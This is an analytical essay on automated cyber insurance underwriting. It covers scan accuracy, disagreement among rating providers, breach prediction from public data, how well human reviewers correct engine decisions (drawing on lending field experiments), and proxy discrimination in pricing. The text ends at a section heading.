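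In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) studies this tradeoff in payment fraud. In Deng's method, a model approves a group of transactions only if recent random audits show that the risk is acceptable, and analysts review the rest. Too few audits delay automation, but too many use up the time it was meant to save. In one simulation that assumed constant risk, the model handled 84.4% of transactions, but analysts still reviewed 24.1% because they also audited some that the model had handled.

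Deng also proves that past audits can't establish the current risk without some assumption about how fast the risk changes. The method therefore allows for the age of the evidence, and in cyber insurance that allowance would sometimes have to be large. For example, an insurer that audited firms running PHP in September 2026 and found nothing wrong would have learned little about their risk in late October.

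Audits can also correct a system that learns from its reviewers. Saketos and colleagues point out that such a system gets no feedback on cases it accepts without review. If a few lucky results make one kind of case look safe, the system stops referring such cases and the error persists. Their method assumes the worst about any kind of case that people have rarely reviewed. Lykouris and Weng instead reserve some review time for the cases the system would learn most from, with no more than one such case waiting at a time.

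None of these audits shows what would have happened to applicants the insurer declined. To find out, the insurer would have to cover some of them, perhaps a random sample of borderline cases with low limits. Even if these firms made claims at twice Coalition's 2021 rate, 100 policies would produce only about five claims in a year. It would be faster and safer to have a specialist review a random sample of declined firms, but this would show only whether the engine had judged their security correctly, not what they would have cost to insure.

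## How accurate are the scans, and what do they miss?

When an engine holds up a quote because of an unpatched server, the decision rests on three assumptions: that the server belongs to the applicant, that it really lacks the patch, and that firms with such servers make more claims. No cyber insurer appears to have published how often its scan is wrong about the first two. Most of the evidence comes from tests of similar tools, which insurers may not use the way the tests did.

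### Does the system belong to the applicant?

Insurers usually start from the applicant's domain name and follow public records to its other systems. Linking internet addresses to a firm is the step most prone to error, for reasons Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) give in *Scoring the Unscorables*. No global directory lists who uses each address. Regional registries such as ARIN record the blocks of addresses they hand out, but often name only the internet provider, so most of the provider's small customers don't appear. Larger organisations may appear, but nothing obliges them to keep their entries up to date, and mergers and subsidiaries make ownership harder to trace. Cloud providers also move addresses between customers quickly, so a correct link can soon become wrong.

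Many small firms rent space from Amazon, Microsoft or Google instead of running their own network, so a scan of their internet addresses mostly examines the provider's equipment. Sarabi and colleagues conclude that insurers should look at the firm's website instead. Karir, one of Sarabi's co-authors, works for SignetRisk Analytics, which could benefit if insurers lost confidence in address-based scans.

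Researchers have had much better results with organisations that hold their own addresses. In *Prefix2Org*, Gouda, Dainotti and Testart (2025) matched blocks of addresses to the organisations registered as holding them. They could check 9.3% of the older-style (IPv4) addresses in use, and their method found 99% of the correct links among those. It made no false links for the two large organisations whose complete records they had. But if a dentist's website runs on a rented server, the registered holder is the hosting company, and the registration doesn't show which customer was using the server on the day of the scan.

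Mapping errors can hurt either the applicant or the insurer. APNIC's *Mapping ASNs to organizations with ASINT* (2025) lists two common errors for network operators to report, which are grouping unrelated organisations together and failing to connect networks with the same owner. An applicant may be blamed for another organisation's server, or an insurer may overlook a server the applicant owns. Only the blamed applicant has a reason to complain, so an insurer that judges its scan by the number of disputes will underestimate how many servers it misses.

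*Risk Assessment*, Rapid7's instructions for a tool that rates companies from outside, says that Rapid7 vets each system before attributing it to a company but still expects "a certain rate of false positives". The instructions don't give the rate.

### Is the finding true?

A scanner can look for a known flaw in two ways. It can read the banner, a short text that many servers send to anyone who connects, and look up whether the software version named there has the flaw. Or it can send a harmless request, called a payload, that a vulnerable system answers differently from a safe one.

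Huang, Griffioen and colleagues (*Trust but Verify*, 2025) compared the results of three commercial scanning services, Shodan, ONYPHE and LeakIX, with their own payload tests. They used a free tool called Nuclei to repeatedly test 104,930 combinations of address and port for 37 known flaws. More than 95% of Shodan's banner-based detections were false. Shodan checked for two of the flaws using both banners and payloads, and the two sets of results had no systems in common. One known cause of false detections is that suppliers sometimes fix a flaw in an old software version without changing the version number, so a patched server still looks vulnerable.

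Payload tests did better than banner detections. The team confirmed most of Shodan's payload-based detections but also found many vulnerable systems that Shodan had missed. They then tested the scanners against known answers by setting up their own servers for ten flaws, some vulnerable and some not. Every server that Nuclei flagged was vulnerable, compared with 86% of those flagged by Shodan and 80% of those flagged by ONYPHE. However, Nuclei found only 79% of the vulnerable servers, while ONYPHE found them all. If Nuclei missed a similar share in the main comparison, about 94% of banner detections would still be false.

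This error rate does not measure the accuracy of an insurer's scan. Huang and colleagues tested 20 of the 8,199 flaws that Shodan tracks through banners and don't consider them representative. Shodan labels such detections "unverified", and insurers may check them further. Coalition's 2021 account of matching software to known flaws doesn't show whether it checked the matches. Accuracy also depends on the kind of finding. A scanner can report an exposed remote desktop as soon as the service answers, without guessing whether anyone has patched it. An applicant disputing a software flaw should therefore ask whether the insurer tested for it or inferred it from a version number.

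Stored scan results can also be incomplete or out of date. In *Censys*, Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe the internet-wide scanner that they build and sell. They estimate that at any time it covers 98% of services on the ten most common ports but 62% across all 65,000 or so. A full pass over every port takes nine months. Cloud services can disappear soon after a scan but remain in the stored results. Censys estimates that its own listings are 92% accurate.

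Networks also block scanners that probe them too often. A firm whose firewall blocks the insurer but lets an attacker through will look safer than it is. An insurer can avoid some of these problems by running a new scan, as At-Bay does, though a scan that has to finish in under a minute may skip some checks.

### How far do rating providers disagree?

Errors in attribution and detection both affect the overall scores that rating companies sell. Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, asked ten providers for an external rating of the University at Albany, where the researchers worked, and four took part.

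| Provider | Score | Share of maximum | Provider's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 482 out of 850 | 57% | High risk |
| Bitsight | 540–570 out of 900 | 60–63% | Bottom 30% of the education sector |
| RiskRecon | 6.8 out of 10 | 68% | Bottom 20% of the education sector |
| ComplyScore | 80 out of 100 | 80% | Grade B |

The percentages don't measure the disagreement well. Bitsight's scale starts at 250, so its score is only 45% to 49% of the way up. ComplyScore's rating was provisional, and the company normally adds a questionnaire. The other three providers broadly agreed that the university was a poor risk.

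The providers agreed less about the reasons for their ratings. Bitsight reported a high likelihood of infected machines on the university's network and found that some devices might already have been exploited. RiskRecon gave the university full marks for showing no signs of a current compromise, and ComplyScore found no infections in the previous 12 months. The providers may have examined different machines, since each decides which systems belong to the university. An insurer that uses the overall score to decide which applicants a person should review might have treated the university the same way with any of the three lower ratings, but one that requires specific fixes would have sent it a very different list depending on the provider.

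Results from one university can't establish how much ratings usually differ, and a university's network has little in common with a small firm's. The only similar test of a small system seems to be an informal one by CyberCompare, which helps companies buy security products. CyberCompare had several vendors scan the same test domain, and their findings differed significantly.

Even providers that find the same flaw may disagree about how serious it is. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared public systems for scoring vulnerabilities and found almost no agreement beyond chance. The systems disagree partly because some are designed to score how much damage a flaw could do and others how likely attackers are to use it. A provider's rating of a flaw therefore depends on which system it chose.

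### Predicting breaches from public data

A scan with many errors could still help an insurer if its results predict losses. *Scoring the Unscorables* has three authors, all of whom had worked on an influential earlier attempt to predict breaches, *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015). The earlier paper describes a model trained on internet scans, blacklists of addresses linked to spam and phishing, and public breach reports. The model used data from before each incident, so its predictions were true forecasts. The method had to link addresses to organisations, so it only worked for those with identifiable networks.

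The 2025 study by Sarabi and colleagues used websites instead. Their crawler visited each site's home page, nine other pages chosen at random and up to nine pages about privacy. It recorded the technologies it could recognise, such as content management systems, advertising trackers and hosting services, as 1,013 variables.

The team collected 817 websites of organisations with incidents in the VERIS Community Database, a public record of security incidents, and 931 websites of ransomware victims listed by the security company BlackFog. The incidents were all from 2022 and 2023. For comparison, the team used 3,971 popular websites that had a privacy policy and no known incident. Their model uses up to 1,000 decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained it on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth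 each time until they had tested every site.

The accuracy measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a random victim a higher risk score than a random non-victim. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored 92.3% on the general incidents, 86.7% on ransomware and 89.2% on both together. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of non-victims, it flagged 78% of the victims of general incidents and 60.5% of the ransomware victims.

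These results are strong, but much of the accuracy comes from knowing the organisation's industry, which an insurer already knows. A model given only the industry scored 90.7% on the general incidents, and adding the website data raised this to 94.9%. The gain was larger for ransomware, from 80.6% to 89.5%. Schools and universities make up a large share of the general incidents, while the comparison group has many information firms, so the model may partly have learned which kinds of organisation end up in a breach database.

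Performance also depended on the kind of incident. A model trained on the general incidents scored only 79.3% on ransomware. The date of the incident mattered less, since models trained on ransomware did about as well on 391 victims from 2024 as on the earlier ones.

The crawler visited the sites after the incidents, so the model could have picked up changes victims made in response. To check, the team repeated the test with archived pages from before each incident. Accuracy fell, but the archived pages yielded only 590 variables. Restricting the newer data to the same variables reduced accuracy by nearly as much, which suggests that the missing variables explain most of the fall.

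An underwriting engine would have to adjust the model's probabilities before using them. They closely match the frequencies in the study's data, but about 31% of the websites in that data belonged to victims. Coalition's claims rate in 2025 was only 1.54%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). If Coalition's policyholders otherwise resembled the study's organisations, a score of 50% would mean about a 3.4% chance of a claim, so an engine that used the unadjusted score would overstate the risk nearly fifteenfold.

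The model is also a poor basis for contingencies. It associates Cloudflare, a service that shields websites from attack, with lower risk, which makes sense. But it also associates the web analytics tool Siteimprove with higher risk, and removing that tool would presumably do nothing for a firm's security.

*Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors* (Guo, Zhang and Quan, 2025) combined public incident databases with 527 business characteristics from the data company Carpe Data, including opening hours and customer reviews. Adding these characteristics, especially the reviews, to revenue and industry improved predictions. The models could predict reasonably well which types of incident an organisation would have, but not how many, which an insurer needs to know to set a price.

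Both studies depend on incidents that became public. Guo and colleagues note that companies are reluctant to disclose incidents and that only about 3,000 of the more than 10,000 records in the VERIS database are rated medium or high confidence. A business with many reviews may simply be better known, so its incidents are more likely to make the news.

### Do ratings predict insurance claims?

Claims records avoid some of these problems. The most detailed public comparison appears to be *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, an October 2022 study by Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker. The broker matched Bitsight's ratings with 12,000 organisations that had bought cyber insurance through it. It counted about 375 malicious attacks that led to a claim or a notice to the insurer between 2018 and 2021, a rate of 2.35% over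 almost 16,000 company-years. The analysts used each organisation's rating from the start of the year, so an attack later that year could not have affected it.

| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, compared with 750 or above |
|---|---|
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

The rating hardly separates good firms from very good ones, but it separates both from the worst. That suits an insurer that uses scans to exclude the worst applicants, as At-Bay did in 2021.

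The report does not state who paid for the study. Bitsight supplied the ratings and hosts the report, but Marsh McLennan did not give Bitsight access to the claims data. A bigger concern is that the report describes no adjustment for an organisation's size or industry. Large organisations have more machines that can go wrong and may attract more attacks, which could explain part of the link.

The result may not apply to simpler scans either. Four components of the rating were more closely associated with incidents than the overall rating was, and two of them measure whether laptops and phones run up-to-date software, which a scan of a firm's servers doesn't check.

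Insurers have published results from their own claims, and all of these results support products they sell. Coalition's figure for unresolved critical findings and At-Bay's for self-hosted VPNs only compare groups of policyholders. By contrast, the insurer Corvus reported that its rate of ransomware claims fell by 65% after it began detecting exposed remote desktops and alerting policyholders, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Ransomware claims reduced by 65% with automated RDP risk detection* (2020). Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the scan.

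At-Bay has since found that 73% of ransomware attacks on its policyholders in 2025 started with a VPN (FF News, *1 in 3 Ransomware Claims Started with SonicWall in 2025*, 2026). This supports scanning for VPNs, since they often have a login page that anyone can reach. But the figure doesn't measure how much a VPN raises a firm's risk, because that would also require knowing how many policyholders use one.

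### Why a useful rating can be wrong about one firm

At Coalition's overall claim rate, 154 of every 10,000 policyholders would claim in a year. If 1,000 of the 10,000 had a poor rating and were 4.8 times as likely to claim as the rest, about 54 of those 1,000 would claim, or 5.4%. About 100 of the other 9,000 would claim, or 1.1%.

An insurer could justifiably charge the two groups very different prices. Yet about 946 of the 1,000 poorly rated firms would have no claim that year, and nearly two thirds of all claims would come from firms with better ratings. The ratings could still be accurate, because even a poorly rated firm has only a 5.4% chance of a claim that year.

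A strong average link between poor ratings and claims can hide individual ratings that are wrong. Suppose one in ten poorly rated firms got that rating only because of somebody else's servers, and is no riskier than a well-rated firm. If the other nine are 5.2 times as likely to claim as well-rated firms, the whole group is still about 4.8 times as likely. The rating would appear to predict claims well, even though one in ten poorly rated firms paid too much or failed to get a quote. So even when the correlation is strong enough to justify using ratings in pricing, it doesn't justify dismissing an applicant who says the server isn't theirs.

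### What an outside view cannot show

A scan from the public internet generally can't show what happens after someone logs in. It can't establish who has administrator rights, whether one stolen password would open every system, or whether the backups work. The chief executive of QOMPLX, which sells risk analysis based on internal data, argued in Insurance Journal that most of the danger is inside the network, because most major attacks involve moving through it to gain more privileges, however the attacker first got in. QOMPLX had an obvious interest in the argument, but the research firm Forrester makes a milder version of it in *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (2026), which warns that external scanning "can only tell you so much" without detailed information about current threats.

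How much this matters depends on the kind of loss. Ransomware often starts with something visible from outside, as At-Bay's VPN figure suggests, but email fraud often does not. In 2025, business email compromise, in which a criminal gets into a company mailbox, made up 31% of Coalition's claims, and funds transfer fraud, in which money goes to a criminal's account, another 27% (Help Net Security, *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft*, 2026).

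Email compromise and transfer fraud together made up 58% of claims but a smaller share of the cost. Email compromise had a frequency of 0.47% and an average loss of $27,000, or about $127 per policy. Transfer fraud had a frequency of 0.42% and an average loss of $141,000, or about $592 per policy. All claims together came to about $1,786 per policy, based on Coalition's overall claim frequency and its average claim of $116,000. So roughly 40% of the cost came from losses that scans are poorly suited to predicting.

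A scan can check the public records of a firm's domain for protections against forged email, and it can search databases of past breaches for employees' passwords. But it can't detect whether the accounts clerk phones a supplier before changing its bank details.

### Do questionnaires fill the gap?

Insurers can ask about whatever the scan can't detect, and there is some evidence that the answers are informative. Marsh McLennan has compared clients' answers to its security self-assessment with their claims. Its *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Response planning ranked fourth among the controls, and the three above it are also largely invisible from outside. Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan research finds cyber incident response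 planning reduces breach likelihood* lists them as software that detects attacks on individual computers, logging and monitoring, and staff training with phishing tests.

The 13% difference is modest, and firms that hold rehearsals probably do other things well too. It is also much smaller than the 4.8-fold difference between the best and worst firms in Bitsight's data, but the two aren't directly comparable because a yes-or-no answer divides firms into two broad groups.

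The larger problem is that automated insurers often don't ask about what their scans miss. Coalition requires most small US firms to answer two questions, which cover none of Marsh McLennan's top four controls. At-Bay's longer form covers attack detection but not staff training.

Even a longer form shows only that a control exists, as the underwriters in the 2020 focus group complained. In Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, Daniel Woods, a researcher who works with Coalition's claims data, says the effect of a security product depends on who manages it, how they configure it and what else is on the network. He contrasts this with an injection, which gives every patient the same dose. Other questions have no reliable answer. Guo and colleagues give the example of annual spending on IT security, which many firms can't separate from the rest of their IT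 budget. Some applicants also give false answers, deliberately or not.

A good question should help most with payment fraud. Cowbell's 2024 requirements for social engineering cover, such as verifying suppliers' bank accounts, target the kind of deception involved in 71% of Coalition's transfer fraud claims. But in 20% of cases, the criminals sent false instructions straight to the bank without dealing with any employee, according to Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). A firm could lose money this way even if it followed its verification procedure perfectly.

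## Do human reviewers correct the engine's mistakes?

Referring a doubtful case to an underwriter makes sense only if the underwriter decides better than the engine would have. Underwriters often disagree widely on the price of the same risk, so the result can depend on who reviews the case.

### How consistent underwriters are without an engine

In 2015, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tested 48 underwriters at a large insurance company. They specialized in insuring financial firms against fraud, and each read a case and put a price on it. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman describing the cases as realistic and routine for these underwriters.

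To measure disagreement, Kahneman took the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters and divided the difference by the average. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*, one underwriter might charge $9,500 and another $16,700. The $7,200 difference is 55% of the $13,100 average. That was the typical result, but the company's executives had expected about 10%. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of *Noise* by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, reports that claims adjusters at the same company typically differed by 43% on what to pay for identical claims.

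The method doesn't require anyone to know the right premium, because two inconsistent decisions can't both be right, as Collins points out in a blog post about the method. The audit therefore shows that many of the prices were wrong, but not which ones.

These errors don't cancel out, because the insurer tends to lose the customer it quoted $16,700 and keep the one it quoted $9,500. One senior executive estimated the annual cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

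The audit covered one company and a different kind of insurance. A cyber underwriter who gets a referral also starts with a scan and often a price from the engine, which should make underwriters' answers vary less. By contrast, an engine with fixed rules treats identical applications identically, so if it misjudges an email product, it repeats the mistake for every applicant that uses that product.

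One remedy in *Noise* is to combine independent judgements. If the disagreement is random, averaging two underwriters' prices would cut the typical gap from 55% to about 39% but would double the work. The extra work might be worthwhile for a policy with a $5 million limit, but hardly for one that earns $2,300 a year.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. Suppose a scan misses an exposed server and the engine gives the firm a good score. An underwriter who trusts the score may approve the firm without asking how its staff log in remotely. The opposite error, often called algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output when it is right. An underwriter who has seen several false alarms might dismiss a real one.

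*Bias in the Loop* (2025) examined people who checked AI-generated suggestions while labelling data, and found that their attitudes towards AI predicted their success better than demographic factors did. The paper also warns that these people's decisions become training data for later systems. If an insurer trains its next engine on past approvals, a mistake that an underwriter approved becomes an example for that engine to copy.

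### What happened in lending

The most useful field evidence comes from lending, where the decision resembles underwriting and a default eventually shows that a loan was a poor risk.

In a randomised experiment with 140,000 car loan applications, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by people and had a 6.8% lower incidence of default. According to the later journal version, people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones, while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly stable.

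This calls into question insurers' tendency to refer complex cases to people. But the experiment compared people with an algorithm and did not test whether people improve an algorithm's decisions by reviewing them. The gap was also wider where underwriters' own interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. And a cyber engine may refer a case because it lacks a decisive fact, which an underwriter can get by asking.

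Automated underwriting's advantage over human underwriters can also shrink when conditions change suddenly. Khoei found that automated underwriting of US car loans became substantially worse relative to human underwriting during the pandemic, in research for a 2026 American Finance Association poster session. The effect was strongest among higher-risk borrowers, whose jobs and incomes were more likely to suffer. Cyber insurers face a similar danger when attackers adopt a technique that past claims don't include.

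Unlike the two studies above, *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) tested whether people can improve on a recommendation they have seen. In its field experiment on loan evaluation, people and the algorithm together outperformed either alone, as Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from a few cases where evaluators noticed that the algorithm's reasons seemed inconsistent and overruled it.

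Evaluators who could see the main factors behind each recommendation didn't disagree with the recommendations much more often than the others did, but their disagreements were more likely to be right. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals.

A cyber underwriter could look for similar contradictions. For example, an engine might mark a firm down for an unpatched email server even though the same file shows that the firm uses a cloud email service. The server may belong to someone else, or the firm may have forgotten to switch it off. The underwriter could ask the firm about the server, but would not know to do so from a score of 62 out of 100 alone.

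### When loan officers added value and when they destroyed it

Other lenders have had less success. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, its engine decided every application without human review. A cap on interest rates then made it harder for the engine to charge risky borrowers more, so it rejected too many applications. The company hired loan officers to make the final decisions. An officer reads the engine's recommendation, meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee handling the application, and sets the loan's terms.

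The researchers analysed about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. They compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the engine's terms. The officers improved on the engine in 52% of cases, and their median effect on profit was close to zero. On average, they reduced profit by 0.5% of the amount lent, because their worst decisions lost much more than their best ones gained.

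That average probably understates what the officers contributed. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have accepted the engine's interest rates, which averaged about 18%, compared with 14.5% from the officers, but some would surely have gone elsewhere. The engine had also recommended rejecting 61% of these loans. For those loans, the main analysis compares the officer's terms with the terms the engine attached to its rejection, so it doesn't measure whether making the loan was better than refusing it. The data also leaves out applicants whom the officers turned down.

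The differences between cases are more informative, since errors in the estimated profit are less likely to explain them.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's effect on profit, as a share of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +0.9 percentage points |
| Officer wrote a long comment | +0.5 points |
| Officer approved the loan in the last working hour on Friday | −0.6 points |
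| Officer had little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.7 points |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.7 points |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.1 points |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.4 points |

These are associations, so they don't prove that making officers write longer comments would raise profits. But they fit the explanation that officers helped when they learned something that wasn't in the engine's data, such as that a borrower involved in a lawsuit was the plaintiff, and did harm when they were rushed, had a reason to be lenient, or had to weigh a complicated set of debts, which the engine could do better.

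### Giving reviewers something to add

An underwriter who sees only the engine's score has little basis for correcting it. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplied lenders with machine-generated credit scores. They randomly gave half the lenders a slider for adjusting the score. Chen and colleagues report that this discretion reduced credit risk on average, especially for private clients without social media accounts. The algorithm may have had less information about those clients.

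Besides more information, reviewers need to know how the machine used it. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) describe a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and an explanation of the machine's output. The combination also reduced gender bias.

A cyber underwriter reviewing a flagged server would therefore need the evidence linking it to the applicant, the method the scanner used to detect the flaw, and a way to contact whoever runs the applicant's systems. The underwriter could then find out whether the applicant still owns the server and whether anyone has patched it.

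Such checks take time. In *AI in Insurance Underwriting*, an article for independent insurance agents, Johnson estimates that a skilled underwriter might evaluate 30 to 40 files a day. In an eight-hour day with no breaks or meetings, that is 12 to 16 minutes per file, about half as long as the Chinese loan officers spent in the meeting alone. If software lets the underwriter handle twice as many files, the time falls to six to eight minutes. That may still be enough if the software has removed data entry, but it leaves little time for a phone call.

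The reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the engine and no strong reason to favour one answer. The Chinese lender displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in their meeting room, and officers with more approvals were likely to get larger bonuses. An insurer could create the same pressure by rewarding underwriters for the number of policies they bind. It could also discourage overrides by requiring underwriters to justify every override but never an agreement, since accepting the engine's answer would then be less work.

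In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to give explicit weight to defaults when evaluating its officers. After that, the officers' use of information from outside the engine added more value, and personal connections did less harm. Peer pressure did as much harm as before, and complexity and fatigue did more, perhaps because the new policy required more thought.

Cyber underwriters get much weaker feedback from claims, which are rare and may be unrelated to the reason for the referral. An insurer could give faster feedback by checking facts. It can often establish within days whether a disputed server belonged to the applicant or whether a promised fix worked. These checks would show the underwriter which kinds of evidence to trust, though not whether the price was right.

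### Should a person make every decision?

Several insurance executives argued in autumn 2026 that people should make the decisions. Mike Maletsky, who works on changes to underwriting at the specialty insurer Hiscox, said in *AI speeds up underwriting, but the decision stays human* (Davis, 2026) that the company uses AI for administrative work and to show underwriters more data, but that an underwriter must say yes or no. His main argument is that no two specialty risks are the same. *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* (Sellers, 2026) attributes this view to Justin Camara, head of the US business of CFC, another specialty insurer.

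The benefits Maletsky describes are faster quotes, lower servicing costs and the ability to handle more business without adding staff. *Hiscox cuts broker turnaround times 75% as AI rollout widens* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a large gain in speed. That gain helps brokers, but it isn't evidence that underwriters make better decisions than the software. If speed were the only goal, the gain would be a reason to remove the underwriter as well.

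Coalition, At-Bay and Mosaic instead let software handle ordinary small applications and use underwriters for exceptions. They too emphasise speed. Coalition reported a claims frequency of 2.4% in 2021 and 1.54% in 2025, so a largely automated insurer doesn't necessarily have more claims. But its customers, their security and the attacks against them also changed over those years, and the fall doesn't show how underwriters would have done with the same applicants.

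Cowbell issues automatic quotes for some products, but an underwriter approves the recommendations of its newer OMNI system. The company reports that new business has grown 53% since it introduced OMNI (Insurance Age, *Cowbell co-founder*). That growth could mean that brokers like the service, but it could also mean that the prices are too low. In *From submission to decision* (Douglas, 2026), Peeyush Rai, the chief executive of the underwriting software company Weav.ai, says an insurer is "doing bad things faster" if it quickly produces many unprofitable quotes.

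Part of the disagreement is about different products. Full automation of decisions remains rare across commercial insurance, according to *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026). An underwriter can spend a day on a large or unusual risk because the premium pays for it. The premium on a small cyber policy can't cover that much time, so a reviewer required to approve every policy could easily end up just clicking to accept the engine's answer. The insurer would then pay for a review without getting much independent judgement. For small policies, it makes more sense to review fewer cases properly, provided the engine can identify the ones that need it.

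At Weav.ai, AI handles about 85% of the work of preparing applications, and people review the 15% where the system has low confidence in a document or a piece of data. This saves work, but people don't see the errors that the system makes with high confidence.

### What an override rate would show

Data on how often cyber underwriters overturn an engine's decisions, and on what happens to those policies, would allow a comparison of the two approaches. Hiscox and Cowbell have instead supported their approaches with figures on speed and growth. The lending studies can't substitute for that data, because a loan officer's skill at judging a borrower may not carry over to judging a firm's backups.

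An override rate alone would be weak evidence of whether reviewers correct the engine's mistakes. Suppose two insurers each review 1,000 decisions, of which the engine got 200 wrong, and underwriters at both overturn 150. Both insurers would have an override rate of 15%, even if underwriters at one overturned mostly wrong decisions and underwriters at the other overturned mostly correct ones.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
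|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overturned | 140 | 30 |
| Right decisions overturned | 10 | 120 |
| Mistakes left after review | 70 | 290 |

Both insurers would report an override rate of 15%. Insurer A's underwriters corrected most of the engine's mistakes, but insurer B would have done better without review.

In many referrals, the engine passes the case to an underwriter without recommending a decision, so there is nothing to overturn. To measure what its underwriters add, an insurer would have to record what the engine would have decided and compare that with the underwriter's decision. It would then need claims data, or a second check by a specialist, to judge which was right.

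Reviewers don't have to be very good if the queue contains many mistakes. In the earlier base-rate example, where about 27% of flagged firms had a serious flaw, a review would cover its cost if underwriters caught about one flaw in seven, as long as they rarely turned away sound firms. For firms close to the referral threshold, they would have to catch about half the flaws. Without data on underwriters' decisions, an insurer can't tell whether its reviewers are good enough to review these borderline cases.

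### Can underwriters keep their skills?

Some executives who favour human judgement worry that AI will weaken it. *‘Garbage in, garbage out’* (Urosevic, 2025) reports that Kate Della Mora of CFC Underwriting answered "Yes, 100%" when asked at a Toronto industry event about junior staff becoming too reliant on AI. Leaders at the event welcomed software that removes routine work but wanted juniors to learn to think critically. Their concern is a plausible opinion, not a measurement of lost skill.

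Juniors may also learn from routine work what an ordinary firm looks like. Underwriters who handle only exceptions see an unusual set of applicants. In the base-rate example, 2% of all applicants have a serious flaw, compared with 27% of those in the review queue. A junior who sees only the queue could come to believe that most small firms have poor security, or might notice that nearly three quarters of the alarms are false and start to dismiss them.

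The Chinese lender offers some indirect evidence. After about two and a half years of automatic decisions, it brought people back, but it hired new loan officers rather than its former ones. Chen and colleagues excluded loans from the first half-year because the officers probably needed time to learn to work with the engine. Even after that, officers did worse in industries where they had handled fewer applications. The study doesn't compare them with the officers who worked there before automation, so it can't show how much skill the company lost.

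Insurers could show juniors typical firms by giving them some of the applications randomly selected for audit. Juniors could also write down their own decision before seeing the engine's. This follows advice in *Noise* to control the order in which people receive information, so that they don't settle on an answer too early. Recording a decision first takes longer, but the insurer can then see what the junior would have decided without help.

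This practice would be most valuable when the engine suddenly becomes unreliable. The Chinese lender could take months to hire and train people, but an insurer facing another flaw like PHP2Shell might have only a few days.

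## Can automated cyber underwriting treat some applicants unfairly?

An underwriting engine can be accurate on average and still make more mistakes about one kind of applicant than another. But insurers are supposed to treat applicants differently when their risks differ, so a decline or a high price isn't unfair in itself. The applicant is also usually a company, which has no race or sex, though its owners and customers do.

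### What counts as unfair

*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the traditional principle of actuarial fairness, which holds that a premium should reflect the expected cost of the risk. If firms with an exposed remote desktop file claims more often, charging them more is fair in this sense, even if most of them are small.

The American Academy of Actuaries' *Potential Bias in Marketing and Underwriting Practices in Property and Casualty Insurance* (2026) defines unfair discrimination as treating classes of policyholders differently without actuarial justification. An automated scan can have this effect if it makes more errors for one group than another. For example, if a scan wrongly flags 5% of firms that run their own servers and 10% of firms on shared hosting, a larger share of the firms on shared hosting pay for a risk they don't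 have, regardless of who owns those firms.

The Academy defines proxy discrimination and disproportionate impact separately. Proxy discrimination occurs when a neutral variable stands in for a protected characteristic such as race or gender. Disproportionate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others, whatever the insurer intended.

A proxy can arise without anyone noticing. Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of firms on shared hosting and firms with their own servers. Firms whose owners are from group A have a 1% chance of a claim, and those whose owners are from group B have a 3% chance, for some reason the insurer hasn't measured. The type of hosting itself doesn't affect the chance of a claim.

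| | Shared hosting | Own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms with group B owners | 75% | 25% |
| Claim rate in the insurer's data | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Claim rate after correcting for the proxy | 2% | 2% |

A model that sees only the hosting would charge firms on shared hosting two thirds more. The correction in the last row comes from Lindholm and colleagues' "discrimination-free premium", on which the 2025 paper builds. For a firm with characteristics *x*, it is

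*premium*(*x*) = Σ *cost*(*x*, *d*) × *P*(*d*),

where the sum runs over every owner group *d*, and *P*(*d*) is that group's share of all policyholders. An ordinary model in effect uses the group's share among firms with the same *x*, which is how hosting picks up the effect of ownership.

The correction conflicts with actuarial fairness, since group A's firms now pay for twice their real risk. It also requires the insurer to know each owner's group, at least while building the model. The 2025 paper develops methods for insurers that can't observe group membership directly.

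### Shared servers and small websites

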